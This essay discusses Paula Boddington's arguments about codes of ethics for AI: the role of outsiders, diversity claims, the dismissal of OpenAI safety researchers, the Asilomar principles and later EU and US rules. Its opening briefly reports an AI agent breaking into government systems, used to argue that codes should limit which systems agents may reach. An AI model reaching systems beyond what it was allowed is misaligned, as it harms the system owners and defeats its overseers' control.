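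The breach supports her view that codes need to cover machine behaviour. A rule forbidding engineers to break into government systems would not have been enough, because an agent broke in. The useful rules would have specified which systems an agent may reach and what stops it when it goes further.

The delay is a more familiar failing. Telling people promptly about a risk to them is one of the oldest professional duties, and it doesn't require understanding a neural network. How serious the lapse was depends on when OpenAI's staff found out, but an ordinary code could have set a deadline for disclosure, counted from that day. Professionals may be unable to fully meet the duty to explain, but they can still meet the duty to disclose, so AI undermines less of the professional model than Boddington's argument suggests.

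Lord Hoffmann's reasoning also works against a developer here. The geologists had no control over Bangladesh's water, whereas OpenAI built and ran the agent, so it had some control, though imperfect.

### Why outsiders need a larger say

Patients and clients have some claim to be heard in any profession. Boddington argued that this claim is stronger in AI, because people usually defer to professionals on the grounds that they understand and control their work. When professionals are struggling to do so, there is good reason to keep the public informed "at the least, and actively involved at best". She also thought that attempts to build ethical behaviour into machines raised questions about choice and responsibility too important to leave to AI professionals.

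Boddington drew on medicine for examples of what outsiders can do. Citizens' groups watch the profession closely, and critics outside it or on its margins have supplied words for its failings. "Medicalisation", for instance, means treating a problem as purely medical and so overlooking other solutions, and "geneticisation" means doing the same with genetics. She wondered whether AI needed its own word and suggested "artificialintelligenciation", though she had little hope that it would catch on.

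Outsiders understand the systems even less than the developers do, so if nobody can predict what a model will do, adding a lawyer and a patient to the committee will not change that. But a code also has to settle which risks are acceptable and who should bear them, and technical knowledge gives developers no special authority on those questions. Outsiders can also have their own interests. Boddington noted that many patient groups lobby and take money from drug companies, and that people who never join a group may think differently from those who do.

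### Does diversity beat ability?

Boddington wanted the people who draft a code to have "diversity of opinion, of experience, and of thinking style". She opposed quotas, partly because one member of a group may not represent the rest. One of her arguments for diversity was that diverse groups solve problems better, citing Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). Davey describes their finding as a comparison between a uniform group of people with very high IQs and a diverse group with lower ones.

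Hong and Page used a mathematical proof and a computer simulation; they tested no people and measured no IQs. The simulation placed 2,000 points on a ring and gave each a random score. Each simulated problem-solver searched for high scores by checking points at fixed distances ahead, such as three, then seven, then eleven, and moved whenever it found a higher score. In a team, each solver took over where the last had got stuck. Teams of the best individual solvers did slightly worse than teams picked at random, because the best solvers tended to check similar distances and so got stuck in the same places.

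The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that the proof had a gap and that the repaired theorem was trivial. The theorem's "best" team is in effect made up of copies of a single solver, who cannot help one another. The theorem also assumes that wherever one solver is stuck, another in the pool can make progress, and a large enough random team is almost certain to include that other solver. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) changed the simulation so that neighbouring points had similar scores, and skill at one problem therefore carried over to others. Teams of the best solvers could then do better than random ones.

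The model has a more basic problem when applied to a code of ethics, because it assumes that every solver agrees on which points score higher. People drafting a code disagree about which options are better, and Boddington wanted a range of opinion because of that disagreement.

She also cited Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010), who did test people and found that some groups performed better across many kinds of task. These groups tended to have socially perceptive members, share the talking evenly and include more women. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) then found that the members' IQs explained most of the difference between groups. A larger analysis by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) supported the original idea and found that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' individual skill. None of these groups was writing a code of ethics, and Boddington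 wrote that the evidence on women's effect on teams was mixed.

Her case is stronger without the claim about performance. People who will live with a technology have a fair claim to be heard, and they may notice things that its admirers miss. Boddington's best example is the small robots that replaced child jockeys in camel races in the Gulf. Technology magazines celebrated the robots as a moral success, but one organisation estimated that 3,000 of the boys had vanished, and it was not clear that the use of child jockeys had ended. She suggested including some people who are "pretty indifferent to technology", who might well have started by asking what had happened to the boys.

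### The OpenAI dismissals

A code also needs people willing to report breaches. Boddington wanted codes to explain how to do this and to protect those who do, and she cited evidence that whistleblowers often fear retaliation and sometimes suffer it despite legal safeguards. She also wanted good lines of communication, so that fewer people would need to blow the whistle.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting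 its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is unclear from these accounts who was right. Companies have good reasons to keep some safety information confidential, since a description of a weakness can help an attacker. But OpenAI, the party the researchers accused, also investigated the dispute, judged it and imposed the penalty. Boddington did not discuss this case, but under her model a professional body would have a role in this kind of dispute.

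Such a body could first have made the rules clearer. Under the ACM's 2018 code, members should report signs of risk, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do not act. They should also keep confidences, and take evidence of wrongdoing only to "appropriate authorities", so each side could quote the code. A body for AI researchers could have said in advance whether an outside evaluator like METR counts as an appropriate authority, and what members may tell such an evaluator. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report grave dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company. METR is a private organisation, so messages to it would seem to fall outside that protection.

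A professional body could also have held its own hearing, read the messages in confidence and published a finding, which might have cleared the researchers' names or supported OpenAI. But without legal powers, it could not have made the company hand anything over. It would also have had little leverage, because OpenAI can hire researchers without a licence, whereas a hospital has to hire licensed doctors.

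In a close precedent from 1972, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California fired three engineers who had taken their worries about its automatic train control to a member of its board. That October a fault in the train control sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont. The IEEE told the court hearing the engineers' lawsuit that an engineer's contract should be read as including a duty to protect the public, but it did so only in 1975, almost three years after they lost their jobs. The engineers settled out of court, and the IEEE gave them an award in 1978.

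## The Asilomar AI Principles: from general statements to working rules

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, company leaders and some lawyers, economists and philosophers to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where they agreed on 23 principles for AI. The institute also funded Boddington's project, but she did not attend because invitations went to the lead researcher on each grant. Her 2017 book ends with a commentary that goes through the principles almost line by line.

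Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on safeguards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Boddington thought the signatories of statements of that kind knew what they were talking about, but that other people, who were likely to have very different interests, needed a say as well. She thought much the same about the 2017 meeting.

### How the participants reached agreement

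The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers collected opinions from recent reports on AI, reduced them to a list, surveyed the participants and revised it. At the conference, small groups discussed the list and sometimes produced several versions of one principle. Everyone then voted on each version, and the organisers kept only those with at least 90 per cent support.

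Boddington noted that the participants had not been chosen to represent their fields, and that about a fifth of them were women, judging by the list of names. She was also uneasy about aiming for consensus. People who disagree can often accept the same sentence if it is abstract enough, so a high vote may partly reflect vague wording. She would have liked to know what the participants had seriously disagreed about, and thought minority opinions could have been valuable for debate.

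Comments the institute collected from signatories suggest she was right to worry. Under principle 19, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed, but it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supported the same principle because he thought safety researchers should assume AI will become "maximally capable". The two would probably have given a funder opposite advice on how to divide a research budget.

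### What the wording leaves open

Five of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern research. Under these, the goal of research is "beneficial intelligence", investors should also fund work on making AI beneficial, and competing teams should not cut corners on safety. Boddington found these hard to disagree with, but asked who would pay for the research into benefits. A private company has to stay solvent, and might count people's dependence on its products as a benefit. She also pointed out that the research principles mention researchers, developers and policy makers but not the public.

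Thirteen more principles concern ethics and values. Principle 7 is that if an AI system causes harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why". Boddington thought this laudable but possibly beyond what engineers could achieve, so she rewrote it. In her version, developers make the causes of harm as traceable as they can, and where the causes can't be traced, someone still takes steps to assign responsibility and provide redress. She had in mind strict liability, which she said doesn't require anyone to establish the cause of the harm. That is slightly too strong, because the victim must still show that the product did the damage, though usually not that anyone was at fault. But strict liability would cover the typical AI case, in which people know which system caused the harm but can't explain its behaviour. Her version is better than the original because it sets out what should happen when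 the cause can't be traced.

Principle 16 is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Boddington noticed that this could mean that some human should choose, or that all humans should be able to. Suppose a hospital manager buys a system that decides which patients to see first. A human chose to delegate the decision, so the hospital has followed the principle in the first sense, even though the patients, and perhaps the doctors, had no choice.

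Under principle 11, AI should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. These can conflict, because cultures differ over which rights people have. Boddington's example was the Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam (1990), which treats dignity as something that true religion can enhance. Human rights lawyers, by contrast, usually appeal to dignity because everyone has it equally. She did not expect a list of principles to settle this, but remarked that people who spend all day removing inconsistencies from computer programs "might have noticed the tensions here".

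Many of her other comments focus on a single word or phrase. Under the principles, people should control the data "they generate", but organisations pool data about many individuals, so it is not obvious whose data they are. (A genomics volunteer's DNA also carries information about her sister.) AI must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty, but what this rules out depends on what counts as unreasonable. The economic gains should benefit all of humanity, but nobody in particular is responsible for distributing them, and governments may be left to deal with the unemployment. Another principle is that countries should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, and she observed that one way to do so "is to let the enemy win".

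Boddington discussed only one of the five longer-term principles, under which superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and all of humanity. She pointed out that ideals can be widely shared even if only a large minority holds them, and that a majority's ideals can do terrible damage to minorities. She suggested phrasing some of the principles as questions and tying them more closely to what is distinctive about AI and to the settings in which people use it.

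### Why a moral theory does not fill the gaps

People drafting a code for AI have to settle such questions starting from the values and institutions they already have, and the technology may change both while they work. Boddington thought that choosing a moral theory and working out what follows from it would suit someone who was completely committed to that theory, was starting from scratch "in some alien world", and had nobody else's opinions to consider.

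Utilitarianism judges actions by the happiness and suffering they produce, which gives it an appealingly simple measure of success. Boddington thought it had worked best for the social reformers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, who used it against obvious and avoidable misery. It is harder to apply when people don't know what will make them happy after a large change. For instance, automation might free someone from a dull job, but the job may also have given them company, a routine and a reason to leave the house.

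Others have turned to virtue ethics, which relies on the judgement of people of good character. The Association of Internet Researchers had suggested that researchers cultivate *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, to handle cases that the rules do not cover. Boddington replied that Aristotle thought few people had it, and that those who did acquired it over many years in a stable society by learning from their elders. Fast technological change removes much of that stability. It is also hard to know whom to trust with such decisions, and her project's website, the University of Oxford's *Developing Codes of Ethics for AI*, includes the warning that "most people think they are one of the good guys".

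She still wanted people to draw on each theory where it helped, and mentioned John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium" as one way to balance theory with particular cases. A person using this method adjusts general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Two people may reach different conclusions this way, which is a problem for a code that has to bind them both.

### Idealised people and idealised machines

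Abstract principles also make it easy to oversimplify people and machines. Boddington's example was driverless cars. Much of the ethical debate about them used versions of the "trolley problem", in which a vehicle must hit either one person or several. This focuses attention on the moment of the crash rather than on why so many people are in cars at all.

People may also forgive a competent human driver who makes a bad decision in a panic, but a car's response seems cold-blooded because somebody programmed it in advance. Boddington quoted a prediction that if driverless cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the US, their makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". The victims would be visible, but nobody would know that a driverless car had saved their life. Demanding near-perfect machines could therefore keep safer cars off the road.

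Her hospital examples show how much depends on the setting. In 2016 surgeons in Oxford used a robot to remove a membrane a hundredth of a millimetre thick from a patient's retina. The surgeon controlled the robot throughout, and it steadied the surgeon's movements to a precision no human hand could reach. Boddington saw this as a clear advance. A robot that helps patients to the toilet is technically much less impressive but raises more questions. In *Rage For and Against the Machine*, a University of Oxford alumni article, she suggested that a "carebot" might be less embarrassing than calling an overworked nurse. She also mentioned that some patients enter hospital continent and leave incontinent, so there is a real problem to solve.

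But in the book she added that routine care gives patients human company and lets staff learn how patients are doing. Healthcare assistants do most of this work. They often know useful things about patients, yet they have low status and may not attend ward meetings. Introducing a robot could change who notices a patient's decline and whether anyone listens to that person. A nurse who switched the robot on would satisfy the Asilomar principle of human control without considering any of this.

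### Two meanings of autonomy

Principle 10 applies to "highly autonomous" AI systems, roughly those that act without step-by-step human direction. In ethics, autonomy is a value, and Boddington described two very different accounts of it. In one, people are autonomous when they set their own rules and live by their own values without outside interference. In the other, which comes from Kant, people are autonomous when they act on reason, which gives everyone the same moral law. A man who lies because it suits him may be autonomous in the first sense but not in Kant's.

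The difference would matter to an engineer told to "respect users' autonomy". On one account a chatbot should help with whatever the user wants, and on the other it might do better to help the user reason well, including about other people. Two committee members could vote for the phrase and expect different products, much as writers on genomics shifted between meanings of "respect for persons". Boddington thought glossaries could help, but a tidy definition might only hide the dispute. She preferred to point out where misunderstandings were likely.

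### When a rule is precise

Precise rules cause other problems. The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) drew up a rule on military research in 2015, two years before the Asilomar participants agreed that countries should avoid an arms race. Under *A Civilian A.I. Policy*, updated in April 2025, IIIM accepts no military funding and refuses to work with a civilian institution if military funds sponsored 15 per cent or more of that institution's projects over the past five years. The institute argues that military money dominates too much AI research and may feed an arms race.

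An administrator can apply this rule with a list of projects and a calculator. But like the rules on "good data sharers" in genomics, it puts much of the burden on people with little money. Boddington thought that a government agency or an international professional body probably would not want to disadvantage researchers who were already struggling.

The percentage may also favour large institutions. A small laboratory with two military projects out of ten exceeds the limit, while a university with a hundred out of a thousand does not, although it does fifty times as much military work. Boddington said that poorer researchers might need special provision under the data-sharing policies. IIIM could make exceptions too, but somebody would have to judge who deserved one. Still, anyone can find this flaw in the Icelandic rule because the rule is exact, whereas the principle that "an arms race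 should be avoided" gives no figure to check.

### Her recommendations

Boddington wanted codes written at more than one level, with broad aims at the top and, beneath them, instructions that engineers could turn into definite steps. The detail would differ between a car for export, a robot for a local care home and a search engine. She also recommended that organisations make someone responsible for institutional memory. That person would keep track of the organisation's past thinking about values, so that staff would notice if they were about to do something their predecessors had ruled out.

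Boddington recommended that organisations admit what they cannot control, and say when a question is too political or too wide for them to settle. They should be open about who sits on an ethics board, how they recruited the members and how the board works, and should give it some independence. A code needs a varied group of drafters, a procedure for revising it and some way of finding out whether it has any effect. She advised against rushing, though some problems would need a quick response. She also wanted organisations to hold a dialogue with the many different groups that make up the public, instead of simply "educating" people about AI.

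Most of this advice is about how to produce a code, and a developer looking for rules to adopt would find few. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, reports a common complaint that AI ethics gives practitioners too little guidance for their daily work, and Boddington's book is open to that criticism. But Ratti also reports the complaint that practitioners who get ready-made ethical tools tend to use them uncritically. Boddington put so much weight on process partly to avoid this.

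Boddington suggested one practical model, adaptive licensing for drugs. A new drug normally goes through years of trials before patients outside the trials can get it. Under adaptive licensing, some patients get a promising drug earlier, while researchers monitor its benefits and side effects in real time. She wondered whether some forms of AI could be released in a similar way.

The comparison is imperfect because adaptive licensing loosens a strict system, and most AI has no such system to loosen. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, made this contrast in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Someone who invents a drug in a garage cannot try it out on the neighbours, since the US drug regulator has to approve trials, but a developer can train a model and share it freely. For AI, adaptive licensing would therefore mean new restrictions. It would also work only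 where someone can withdraw the product. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

### From codes to standards

In *Normative modes* (2020), her chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Boddington still held that codes were useful but had limits and dangers, and that they rested on wider values which their authors might not state. She now gave more attention to standards, the technical specifications that engineers build and test against, and thought them especially useful for technical goals. In 2017 the engineering association IEEE was already developing standards on bias, transparency and control of personal data, according to the University of Oxford.

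The IEEE's 2021 standard on transparency sets out levels of transparency that a tester can check, with separate scales for groups such as users and accident investigators. A developer can aim for a particular level, whereas it is hard to know when one has done enough to meet the Asilomar principle that it should be "possible to ascertain why" a system caused harm. But measuring a system's transparency does not settle whether a court should use it.

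That may be why the 2020 chapter also moves towards larger questions. Boddington argued that AI could greatly change how people think about value, and that judging how humans will fare requires some view of human nature. Her 2023 textbook continues in this direction, with chapters on methods in applied ethics and on what a person is. It mainly aims to teach readers to reason about AI, and it uses case studies and exercises, as the genomics book had used study questions. It devotes a much smaller share to writing codes than the 2017 book did.

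### The case for general principles

Defenders of the Asilomar principles can reply that they were useful because they were general. The Future of Life Institute meant them to start a discussion, and people who disagree about details may still need common ground to begin one. Broad wording also makes principles easier to endorse and quote. More than 5,700 people have signed the Asilomar principles, and a resolution introduced in California's legislature in 2023, reproduced by LegiScan, quotes them at length.

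Precise demands can also go out of date quickly. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers passed that threshold long ago. The institute's 2025 statement names no specific model and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The 2017 research principles left out the public, but the 2025 statement makes public support a condition, without specifying how much would count as strong.

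Boddington accepted much of this. She thought aspirational principles had a place alongside codes that people can act on, and she welcomed the Asilomar list as an early step. General principles do the most harm when an organisation adopts them and then treats its work on ethics as finished.

### European and American rules

Governments have since begun to write more detailed rules. Boddington's recommendations are useful for judging them, though she did not make the comparisons that follow.

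The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from more than a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to every company that sells such models in Europe. Following the code is one way to show compliance with the Act. This is close to the layered arrangement Boddington wanted, with general duties in the law and practical steps in the code. For example, developers of the most powerful models who sign the code agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

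The code also has the institutional backing that the Asilomar principles lacked, because the European Commission can fine companies that break the underlying law. But it keeps some of the principles' vagueness, because each company writes its own safety framework and proposes which risks are acceptable. Much therefore depends on how hard European officials are willing to question those proposals.

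Transformer described the SAFE AI Act in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This US discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The liability provision resembles Boddington's revision of principle 7, since a victim could get redress even if nobody could explain the model's behaviour.

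Like an in-house ethicist, the evaluators would learn things from the company's staff that never appear in the paperwork, but they would not depend on the company for their jobs. They might still come to see things as their hosts do. The US nuclear regulator normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one power plant for this reason. Congress has not passed the SAFE AI Act, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, by which time the companies will probably have released several more generations of models.
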